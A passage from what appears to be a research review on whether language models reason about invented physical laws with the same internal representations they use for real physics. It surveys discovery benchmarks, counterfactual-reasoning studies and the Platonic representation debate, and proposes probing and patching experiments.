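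Each trial had four stages: find the rules, rewrite them in a form someone else could apply, predict new cases, and review the earlier work for mistakes. Every stage ran in a new session that received only the written output of earlier stages. A list of banned words, including "acceleration" and "momentum", stopped the models from answering in textbook terms. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and, in the first two worlds, also organise its rules well. Each model had five trials per world.

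| Model | $F = mv$ | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All three | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The models handled $F = mv$ better than the totals suggest. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Judged on physics alone, 9 of the 15 trials passed. Gemini failed to find the rules in four trials, which Zhang attributes to the model reverting to $F = ma$. But in three of those four, it made correct predictions from its own rules, so those rules can't simply have been Newton's.

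Failures in Aristotle's world are harder to interpret, because much of what happens there also happens in ours. A real cart stops soon after someone lets go, and real smoke rises. A model that explains the smoke by density has broken the rules of the test without making a false prediction. The marking was also strict, since even naming a real-world idea to reject it counted as using it. In one failed trial, Claude wrote that it would not silently import the standard answer that a feather falls just like an iron ball. Zhang lists this as a leak of real physics, but a model that keeps track of both worlds might well write the same thing.

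### Right direction, wrong size

The main result comes from Decay World, where the models made 60 numerical predictions. They got the direction of change right in all 60, but the size right in only 37. In the other 23, they calculated the size from a real-world relation. Most often, they assumed that energy was the decaying quantity and calculated the other quantities from it.

A spring shows how this goes wrong. Under the world's rule, a swing of 10 cm shrinks to $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$ cm in 100 seconds. In real physics a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, $E \propto A^2$. If the energy loses 1 per cent per second, the swing shrinks by the square root of that factor:

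$$A = 10 \times \sqrt{0.99^{100}} \approx 6 \text{ cm}$$

This answer uses the invented rate but a real relation between energy and swing.

Zhang concludes that the models have a strong qualitative grasp of an unfamiliar world, but that their calculations break down when one rule has to cover several kinds of system. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. Everything in Decay World shrinks, but real springs also stop bouncing, tea cools and tops slow down, so a model could predict the direction of every change from what it knows about the real world. A world in which dropped glasses rise would be a better test, because real-world knowledge would give the wrong direction.

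Some of the wrong sizes may also come from an inconsistency in Decay World's rule. Decay World keeps ordinary gravity, under which the height of a bounce is proportional to the square of the ball's speed, so a 1 per cent loss of speed should reduce the height by about 2 per cent. Under the rule, however, both fall by 1 per cent. A model's prediction could therefore depend on which quantity it applies the 1 per cent loss to. The $F = mv$ world doesn't have this inconsistency, and none of the 45 numerical predictions there had both the right direction and a real-world size.

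The fall from 6 passes to none also exaggerates the difference in difficulty. A trial in Decay World failed if any of its predictions was wrong. If each numerical prediction has a 62 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a model gets all four right only about 14 per cent of the time, or in roughly two trials out of 15.

Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models, and Zhang doesn't claim to rank them. Even zero passes out of 15 is only weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since a model that passes 18 per cent of the time would fail all 15 trials about 5 per cent of the time.

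The judging adds more uncertainty. A Claude model and a GPT model marked every answer, and they disagreed so often in each world that a human had to settle the disputes. The human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes over content in Aristotle's world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the $F = mv$ world. In Decay World, the GPT judge reported banned words that did not appear in the answers and objected to words that were not banned. The human checked only disagreements, so any mistake both judges made remains in the results. The models also reviewed their own answers poorly, reporting no physics mistakes in 22 of the 30 trials that contained one.

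### Finding a law by experiment

Zhang's models had to explain a fixed list of observations, but in *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) let models collect their own. The researchers built 22 simulated worlds and tested 11 models, telling each that the laws might differ from ours. For up to 16 rounds, a model chose where to release particles and when to measure them. It then submitted a law as code, with an explanation in words. To pass, the code had to predict new paths accurately, and another model had to score the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

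Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent on a single attempt and 36 per cent in five. The best open models passed 9 per cent in five attempts, and four of the 11 models never passed any.

In one world, the force between two particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion:

$$F(t) \propto \frac{\cos(\pi t / 2)}{r}$$

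where $r$ is the distance between them and $t$ is the time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the particles for long enough to see the reversals and found the law. In another, it measured only over very short times and settled on a steady attraction. During the first tenth of a time unit the force changes by about 1 per cent, so that mistaken law fitted its data well.

Both leading models failed on worlds with hidden parts. One world contains three kinds of particle whose strengths are in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2, but in all ten runs the models proposed the same strength for every particle. In two of those runs, Claude found signs of different strengths in its data but dismissed them as overfitting. Another world contains ten invisible masses, which neither model proposed in any run. Claude once measured an acceleration there 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, but attributed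 it to noise and chaotic motion.

This last failure is hard to blame on overreliance on real physics, which would have supplied the right idea. Astronomers explain similar anomalies by dark matter, and the models' training data certainly covers it. Wiemann and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 failed runs, including its own, by their main cause. It judged that only 15 failed because the model did not consider the right kind of law. It attributed the rest to poor experiments, faulty code, stopping too early and similar problems.

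Better exploration can help. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent for the same benchmark that also receives measures of how badly its current law fits the data and which conditions it has not yet tried. In the world with three kinds of particle, this agent found the ratio 1 : 3 : −2 and got full marks for its explanation.

Agents tend to try familiar laws while searching for an answer. *Unsatz* (2026), a test in which agents look for hidden equations, counted how often their programs matched a named law, such as exponential decay. At least one program did so in 449 of 717 episodes, and in 360 of those the agent's final answer was something else. Agents that can check their guesses against data can evidently start from a familiar law and then drop it.

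### Newer models

Models released since the summer of 2026 do better at some of these tasks but still struggle with others. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added new terms to published scientific formulas and built simulators that followed the altered versions. For example, they added a term for distance to a formula for how the ground shakes in an earthquake. Models had to recover the altered formulas by querying the simulators. GPT-6 scored 72.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.3.

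These results are less impressive than they look, because a model that recovers the published formula without any of the new terms already scores 50 per cent. Ten of the 14 models were close to that mark, at between 42 and 53 per cent. Memory can't fully explain the results, since even Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce only 44 per cent of the published formulas from the names of their variables. Still, Huang and colleagues found that models that recovered a known law didn't always find the new terms.

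In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models push and throw balls in a simulated room and build their own instruments. They gave the models no task and no hint that anything was unusual, but in 14 of the 15 scenes one physical law differed from real-world physics. GPT-6-Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, discovered the changed law in 16.7 per cent of its runs. The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, did not discover it in any run.

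To count as a discovery, a report had to state the correct law and support every claim with experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6-Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but often incomplete. In one, it established that red balls attracted each other but not how the attraction depended on distance. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent, so part of the difficulty is noticing that there is something to explain.

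Errors in the opposite direction were also common. In the one scene with ordinary physics, judges rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming an altered law that didn't exist or explaining ordinary motion without enough evidence. Once a model considers that the physics might be unusual, it may miss an ordinary explanation, such as a ball already moving before the push.

Models can still assume familiar physics when they are shown videos of altered physics. In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) asked models about simulated videos in which gravity, friction or bounciness had changed. The open model Qwen3.8-27B usually answered that nothing had changed, and it gave the same answer when the options were reordered. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the test, scored 55.9 per cent overall with the videos and 36.7 per cent from the questions alone.

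### Reasoning from a stated premise

A model that has to discover a law can fail for many reasons unrelated to its knowledge of real physics. Stating the unusual premise outright removes most of them. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) did this with logic problems, testing 11 models, all now old, on arguments from six datasets. The models averaged 72 per cent on arguments whose conclusions agreed with common knowledge and 58 per cent on those whose conclusions contradicted it, even though they were instructed to reason only from the premises.

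Negation widened the gap, but longer chains of reasoning did not. The gap was small for simple arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B", but exceeded 30 points for arguments that rule something out, such as "The glass rises or it hovers. It doesn't hover. So it rises."

Joishy and colleagues then had the models classify a statement as believable or not before starting on the logic. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by about 4. The benefit disappeared when they requested both the judgement and the reasoning in a single prompt. They suggest that the separate step helps a model keep its stored knowledge separate from the rules of the task. If so, the models already had information about the conflict but didn't use it well until they had stated it. Alternatively, any preliminary exchange might help, which researchers could test by asking an unrelated question first.

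A model reasoning under invented physical laws has to combine them with its knowledge of the real world, most of which still applies. If glasses fall upwards, for example, they are still brittle. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates this with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer it, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

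They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on chains of cause and effect, with yes/no questions on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the premise does | Example premise | Accuracy without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | 60 to 75% |
| Contradicts knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Close to 50% |

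In the last case, the question might be whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The models' answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes followed what the models had already learned. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90 per cent but barely helped with contradictions.

The wording may have contributed to the poor result. One prompt asked whether the rain would "logically cause" the growth and invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so answering about real rain was arguably allowed. Asking "in this world, does heavy rain help cacti grow?" would remove the ambiguity.

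Yamin and colleagues avoided these confusions by training small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts. After further training on hypothetical questions, the models learned to use a premise, but they often changed their answers even when the premise was irrelevant to the question. When the hypothetical questions were part of the original training instead, accuracy approached 100 per cent on every type of question. Transformers can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the rest, and these models learned to do so faster when a special token marked each question as hypothetical.

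### The contrast with real physics

The best current models make few mistakes on real physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 92 per cent of them without web access, and GPT-6-Astra solved 98 per cent with it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used expert re-grading and found that the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

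GPT-6-Astra scored both 98 per cent on Chandra and colleagues' problems and 16.7 per cent in the simulated room, so the contrast isn't just between newer and older models. But the tasks have little in common. Chandra and colleagues' problems are well-defined calculations that use known methods, and they point out that choosing the right question is a separate skill. The simulated room tests that skill almost exclusively. A fair test of how an altered law affects performance would keep the task the same, for example by stating the law and asking for the speed after 4 seconds, once with $F = ma$ and once with $F = mv$. Current models would very likely get both right, so the test would need longer problems in which a model could mistakenly use a real-world relation halfway through.

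Models also make such mistakes on real-world physics problems. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports that models working on research-level physics often silently change a given quantity or add an assumption that makes the problem look familiar. Some apparent failures to reason under invented laws may therefore come from a general habit of turning hard problems into easier ones.

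### One system or two

When a model is given an invented law but answers using real physics, it may have a single system for physical reasoning and have failed to override the real law. Or it may represent the invented world separately, while its ordinary physics runs alongside and sometimes supplies the answer. The first explanation would be good evidence for a shared representation, and the second would count against one.

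In the $F = mv$ example, a wrong answer of 12 doesn't show whether a model uses one system for both real and invented physics or a separate system for each. Under both laws, the first step is to divide 6 by 2. Under $F = mv$, the result, 3, is already the speed. Under $F = ma$, it is an acceleration that still has to be multiplied by the time, which gives 12. A model with one system might do this multiplication under $F = mv$ too, because that step usually follows the division. A model with two systems might compute 3 and 12 separately and output the wrong one.

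Mixed answers are more informative. A model using only real physics would predict that the spring in Decay World, which moves on a frictionless track in a vacuum, keeps its full swing of 10 cm. A model using only the invented rule would predict 3.7 cm. The answer of 6 cm requires combining the invented rate with the real relation between energy and swing in one calculation, which two self-contained systems competing to give the final answer would not do. If Zhang is right that most of the wrong sizes arose this way, they favour a shared system with an incomplete override, or at least two systems that exchange intermediate results. The evidence is limited, however, because models that write out their work can combine a rule from the prompt with a remembered formula in their written text, whatever their hidden states look like.

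The near-chance results on contradictory premises don't settle whether a model uses one system or two. The answers varied between the stored fact and the stated one, which looks more like competition between two systems, but a yes/no question doesn't allow a mixed answer, so a single system would produce the same pattern. The benefit of flagging a conflict first is also ambiguous, because it could help a model adjust one system or choose between two.

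A model's correct answers about hypothetical scenarios may be better evidence than its slips that it represents real and imagined scenarios in the same way. To conclude that the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy if Paris were, a model has to apply a stored fact about the real Paris, that the tower is there, to the hypothetical one. But the model could still convert that fact into a separate encoding first.

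Ablating the neurons that a model uses for real mechanics would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model has one system, its answers about the $F = mv$ world should get worse too. If it has two systems that interfere, it should answer 3 more often and 12 less often.

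## Whether imagined scenes resemble the representations of vision models

Wrong answers about an invented world can't show whether a language model has one system for physics or two. Another approach is to compare its hidden states with those of a vision model that learned from images without text. What the vision model encodes about a broken glass comes from how broken glass looks. If text and images reflect the same world, a language model told to picture a scene might organise scenes much as a vision model does. One of Lepori and colleagues' plausibility vectors correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence, but their study didn't include a vision model.

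### Two shadows of one world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. An image and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the event itself. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

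Researchers can't compare two models' hidden states number by number, because the lists differ in length and the same position means different things in each. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Suppose that a collection of 1,024 captioned images includes one of a broken glass. The vision model picks out the ten images whose hidden states are closest to that image's, and the language model does the same with the captions. If three of the ten items are the same in both lists, the score for the broken glass is 3/10 = 0.3. The *neighbour overlap* is the average over all $n$ items:

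$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^{\text{text}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$. Two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its neighbours overlap with those of vision models. The overlap is modest. OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, shares 13.5% of its neighbours with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions.

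The hypothesis is harder to apply to fiction. A photograph of a smashed glass and a news report about it have the same accident as their cause, but there is no real tower behind a painting of a wizard's tower and a novel about one, so any resemblance comes from conventions that painters and novelists share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that convergence alone doesn't establish what the representations are about. Two models might agree because of accidental correlations in their data.

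### Telling a model to see or hear

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested whether a prompt can make a language model's representations more similar to those of vision and audio models. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained only on text. Each prompt contained a caption and either told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, told it to imagine hearing it, or gave neither instruction. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over those tokens and over all layers. They compared these averages with the hidden states of the vision model DINOv2 for matching images and of BEATs, a model trained only on sound, for matching recordings.

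In the largest model, the instruction to see raised the overlap with the vision model and lowered the overlap with the sound model. The instruction to hear did the opposite. When the model wrote 256 tokens, however, either instruction increased both overlaps. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because many sounds, such as barking, come from things that also have a typical appearance.

The effect depends on the text the model writes. When the researchers took the hidden states from the prompt alone, adding an instruction to see or hear reduced the overlap. One caption describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of skink and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see the caption, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours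 were other foods, as they were for the vision model.

To test whether the sensory language mattered, Wang and colleagues rewrote the model's texts without words for sights, sounds and other sensations but kept the events. The overlap fell for both images and sounds. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered it, and replacing the caption with random visual words lowered it further, so the words have to suit the scene. Rewriting visual descriptions as descriptions of sounds moved the hidden states away from the vision model and towards the sound model.

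These controls favour the explanation that the overlap comes from shared content. A model that writes about egg and shrimp has hidden states about egg and shrimp, and the photograph shows the same things. The results don't require anything like a mental picture separate from the text. Two further findings fit this explanation. Telling the model to "describe" a scene can produce more overlap than telling it to "imagine" one. A prompt that reports that some people imagined seeing the scene produces much less overlap than a direct instruction, so a passage in a novel where a character pictures a falling glass might not have the same effect.

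Larger models generally had more overlap under the matching instruction, and their hidden states separated seeing from hearing more clearly. Without an instruction, the smaller models' hidden states resembled those for seeing even when the caption described a sound.

Telling a model to picture a scene can also help it answer questions about that scene. Wang and colleagues had another model write captions for the images in a visual test, then gave Qwen3-14B only the captions and 2,334 yes/no questions. Telling it to imagine seeing what each caption described raised its accuracy from 64.78 to 67.14 per cent, or about 55 more correct answers. The prompt didn't help with questions that needed arithmetic or translation, which suggests that it did more than make the model try harder.

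The instruction can also mislead the model. The caption "MOLA map of Suess" belongs to a map of Mars. Without a cue, the model correctly explained that MOLA is an instrument that measured the planet's surface. When told to see the map, it speculated that Suess might be in Narnia or *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and its overlap with the vision model fell.

In this experiment, "imagine" means only that the model adds sensory detail to captions from ordinary collections of images and recordings. None of the tests measures whether the model organises impossible scenes as a vision model would. One could test this with computer-generated images of glasses falling upwards and captions that describe them.

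### Scores that rise with model size

Critics of the Platonic hypothesis have concentrated on how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores rise with a model's size even when the models have nothing in common. The problem is worst for measures that use all the similarities between items at once, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when two models agree on them up to scale. If one shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, the average CKA score should ideally be zero. In fact it is

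$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions along which their hidden states vary substantially. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *From Plato to Aristotle*, their reply to several of the critics. With 1,024 items, two models with 200 effective dimensions each would score about 0.20 on shuffled captions, and two with 400 would score about 0.39. Larger models could therefore appear to converge when they do not.

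Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer models give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled items to find a threshold $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the real score $s$:

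$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The adjustment turns a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

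Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, and it can grow faster than the real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the corrected score still tended to rise with size. They conclude that it is still unclear whether models converge on overall structure.

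This dispute largely doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' main result. They compared one model with itself under different prompts, so its width and depth stayed constant, and they averaged over layers instead of choosing the best-matching pair. They also used neighbour overlap, whose chance level doesn't depend on the model's width.

### Broad agreement and fine detail

A more serious problem is that the test used only 1,024 images. If a collection that small has only two photographs of cars, both models are likely to pick one as the nearest neighbour of the other. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million images. In a collection that large, the vision model may pick a different car seen from the same angle, while the language model picks the same make from another angle. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language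 model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

As the collection grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours get much closer to it, so matching them becomes a stricter test. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this change of scale. It can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

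More detailed captions improve the agreement between language and vision models only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for images of everyday objects and animals, and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement on the overall ranking of similarities was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision models. Missing details in the captions therefore can't explain the whole gap.

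The tendency for more capable language models to overlap more with vision models may also be levelling off. Recent language models score higher than older ones on reasoning tests, but their overlap with DINOv2 hasn't risen as the older models' results predicted. The trend partly continues when ability is measured by tests closer to plain text prediction.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and not between local and global structure. To compare global structure, they connected all the items in each model's space with the shortest possible network of links, and counted the links that two models shared. This score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree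 about its length:

$$w = e^{-\left|\log d_A - \log d_B\right|/\tau}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two lengths after rescaling, and $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how much disagreement the measure allows. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau = 0.01$. Across the 204 pairs of models, the neighbour score kept about 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its value at these three settings, and the network score fell almost as fast. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the fall itself because any stricter test would lower the scores. The same pattern appeared for videos and text.

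However, the evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. As Shi and colleagues point out, the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the global measure mostly repeats the local measure with a single neighbour.

Even after these criticisms, language and vision models broadly match in which scenes they represent as similar. The match is well above chance and, among the older language models, was stronger in the more capable ones. Wang and colleagues' experiment used small collections of about a thousand items, so the instruction to see probably improves this broad match. Two models could have a high overlap and still differ in how they encode a small difference between similar scenes, such as whether a glass on a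 stone floor is whole or broken.

### Where models lose the physics of a video

Models that accept video let researchers study more directly how visual and verbal representations of physics connect. These models typically contain a vision encoder, a language model, and a small *projection* that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) examined nine such models from three families, the largest with 78 billion parameters. They used 4,096 simulated videos from GRASP, a test of intuitive physics. Half show something impossible, such as a dropped ball stopping in mid-air.

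When asked whether a video was physically plausible, even the best models were right only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Probes did much better, and in the best case a probe on the vision encoder's output was 85 per cent accurate. For all nine models, probe accuracy was lower in the language model's final layer, even when the prompt explained which events should count as impossible. The projection usually lowered accuracy too, but raised it in two models.

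The loss seems to occur in two places. Information about plausibility becomes harder to read between the vision encoder and the end of the language model. Probes on the language model's final layer still did better than chance, but its answers were barely better than chance, so the model also fails to use some of the information that remains.

These probes had a hidden layer of 512 units, so they could compute part of plausibility themselves rather than read it from the model's representations. They also learned from videos of the same 16 scenes as the test videos, and may have picked up cues specific to each scene, such as where the ball ends up. Testing them on a new kind of violation would show whether they detect plausibility in general.

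On IntPhys 2, a harder and more realistic test, the probes did no better than chance anywhere in the model, including the vision encoder. This may be because Ballout and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole video, which discards much of the order of events. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that the choice of probe matters a great deal. On one test of paired videos, simple linear probes on the V-JEPA family of video models scored 43 to 48 per cent. Probes that could follow changes over time scored above 93 per cent, though such probes helped less on IntPhys 2.

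*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found two kinds of failure in a set of 12 models. Some visual information never appeared in the vision encoder, and some appeared there but didn't affect the language model's answer. Video generators usually work on a compressed version of the video. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes can't tell plausible from implausible videos using the compressed version, but they can using the generator's internal states, so the generator must compute that information itself.

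If a language model had one encoding of impossible events for text and video, a video of a ball hanging in mid-air should activate it. Researchers could test this by building a difference vector from sentences, as Lepori and colleagues did, and applying it to the language model's hidden states while it processes the video. The test might fail because the projection does not pass on the relevant information, so a failure would not show that stories and news reports have separate encodings.

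### Models that predict the next scene

Language and vision models may overlap little on details because neither kind learned to predict physical events from actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that learn to do this. Each network takes in images of a simulated task, such as moving through a maze or pushing a rope, and predicts the next image's encoding after a given action. They combined the same predictor design with different vision encoders, which they kept fixed. The encoders included versions of DINOv2, two other transformers (SigLIP and MAE), and ResNet, an older design that is not a transformer.

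In most tasks, the SigLIP and MAE predictors' neighbours overlapped more with a DINOv2 predictor's neighbours as training went on. The encoders were already somewhat alike, but this doesn't explain the rise. After one round of training, the overlap between predictors was usually lower than the overlap between their encoders, and it often recovered by the tenth round. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders. With longer training, the overlap between predictors sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

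The ResNet predictor still organised scenes differently from the others, but it reached its goal in the maze 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the four DINOv2 predictors. A network can evidently be useful for planning without sharing the others' way of organising scenes.

Li, Ma and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small networks to convert between them. The table shows how often the combined predictors reached the goal in two of the tasks.

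| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded every time in the maze and 86 to 90 per cent of the time in the wall task. The combinations therefore keep much of the original ability in the maze but often lose it in the harder wall task. Combining predictors gives stronger evidence of similarity than neighbour overlap does, because the later layers have to use what the earlier ones provide. But a trained converter can translate between two quite different encodings if both contain the necessary information, so success shows only that the predictors' encodings are compatible after translation.

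### Agreement between models and encodings within one

Even perfect agreement between a language model and a vision model would not show that the language model has a shared representation of real and imagined events. Let $x_i$ be the vision model's hidden state for scene $i$, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the language model encodes the scene as $(x_i, 0)$ when it appears in a news report and as $(0, x_i)$ when it appears in a fantasy novel. Within either frame, the distances match the vision model's exactly:

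$$\lVert (x_i, 0) - (x_j, 0) \rVert = \lVert (0, x_i) - (0, x_j) \rVert = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

A researcher who tested news reports and novels separately would find a neighbour overlap of 1 in both. But the two encodings are perpendicular, so a probe for "broken" would not transfer between them. Every scene in a news report would be a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from every scene in a novel, so the wizard's broken glass would be no closer to the waiter's broken glass than to an intact glass in a news report.

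Mixing the two kinds of text in one collection would reveal this separation. If the news report nearest to the passage about the wizard's broken glass were usually about another broken glass, the encodings would share something. But neighbour overlap couldn't show whether the model uses what they share when it predicts what happens next.

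## How to test directly for a shared representation

To find out whether a model encodes a broken glass the same way in news and in fantasy, researchers would have to move the encoding from one to the other and see what changes. Nobody appears to have done this. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study in which researchers trained a probe for a physical property on factual text and tested it on fiction, or swapped hidden states between the two. The closest transfer result is still that of Ying and colleagues, whose probes detected truth rather than a physical property.

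Two other experiments come close to a swap, but they change how a text presents things, whereas a test of shared physics has to change the physical event and keep the presentation the same. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) patched hidden states from metaphorical sentences, such as "The idea is bright", into literal ones, such as "The sunlight is bright", while the model labelled each sentence as metaphorical or literal. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) intervened on parts of a model associated with how story-like a text is.

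### One accident in four frames

Suppose a model reads this text: "The red cup was glass and the blue cup was steel. Mara let go of both. The red cup travelled two metres before it hit stone, and the blue cup travelled two centimetres before it hit stone. The red cup is now". The obvious next word is "broken". If we swap "glass" and "steel", or "metres" and "centimetres", or both, we get three more versions, and the red cup is probably whole in each.

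All four versions contain the same words, so a probe can't identify the broken cup just by detecting "glass" or "metres". The text also omits the direction in which the cups fell, so it works equally well for a tower where things fall upwards and the stone is the ceiling.

An opening sentence sets the frame.

| Frame | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Factual report | This newspaper report describes what happened when Mara visited the old tower. |
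| Realistic fiction | This short story describes what happened when Mara visited the old tower. |
| Fantasy | This fairy tale describes what happened when Mara visited the old tower. |
| Altered laws | In this world things fall upwards, and Mara visited the old tower. |

Each opening has twelve words, but the openings should match in token count rather than word count, so that the accident always starts at the same position. Four frames and four versions of the accident make 16 texts per scene.

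Each frame needs several openings, because a direction can depend on the wording used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of wording and built a direction from each. Two directions from the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but two from different wordings averaged only 0.37. Ordinary cosines can exaggerate such differences, but the conclusions also changed with the wording. The probe's score rose with model size under one wording (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82).

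Noël estimated that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of comparisons between models only from 0.018 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The cup experiment therefore needs many different openings for each frame. Some could name the genre, and others could show it, for example with a candle that lights itself.

Tests should also vary the names and objects. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) is a useful template. It uses stories about ordinary objects, objects with made-up names and objects that don't belong in the scene. If a text explains that a "dorvel" is as brittle as chalk, the model can't have memorised what happens when a dorvel falls two metres.

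Testing for the direction of gravity requires a separate set of texts, because a truthful news report can't describe a glass that falls upwards. Researchers could use reports about corks, which fall when released in air and rise when released at the bottom of a water tank. They could train a probe for direction on an equal number of each and test it on the cup in the upward-falling tower.

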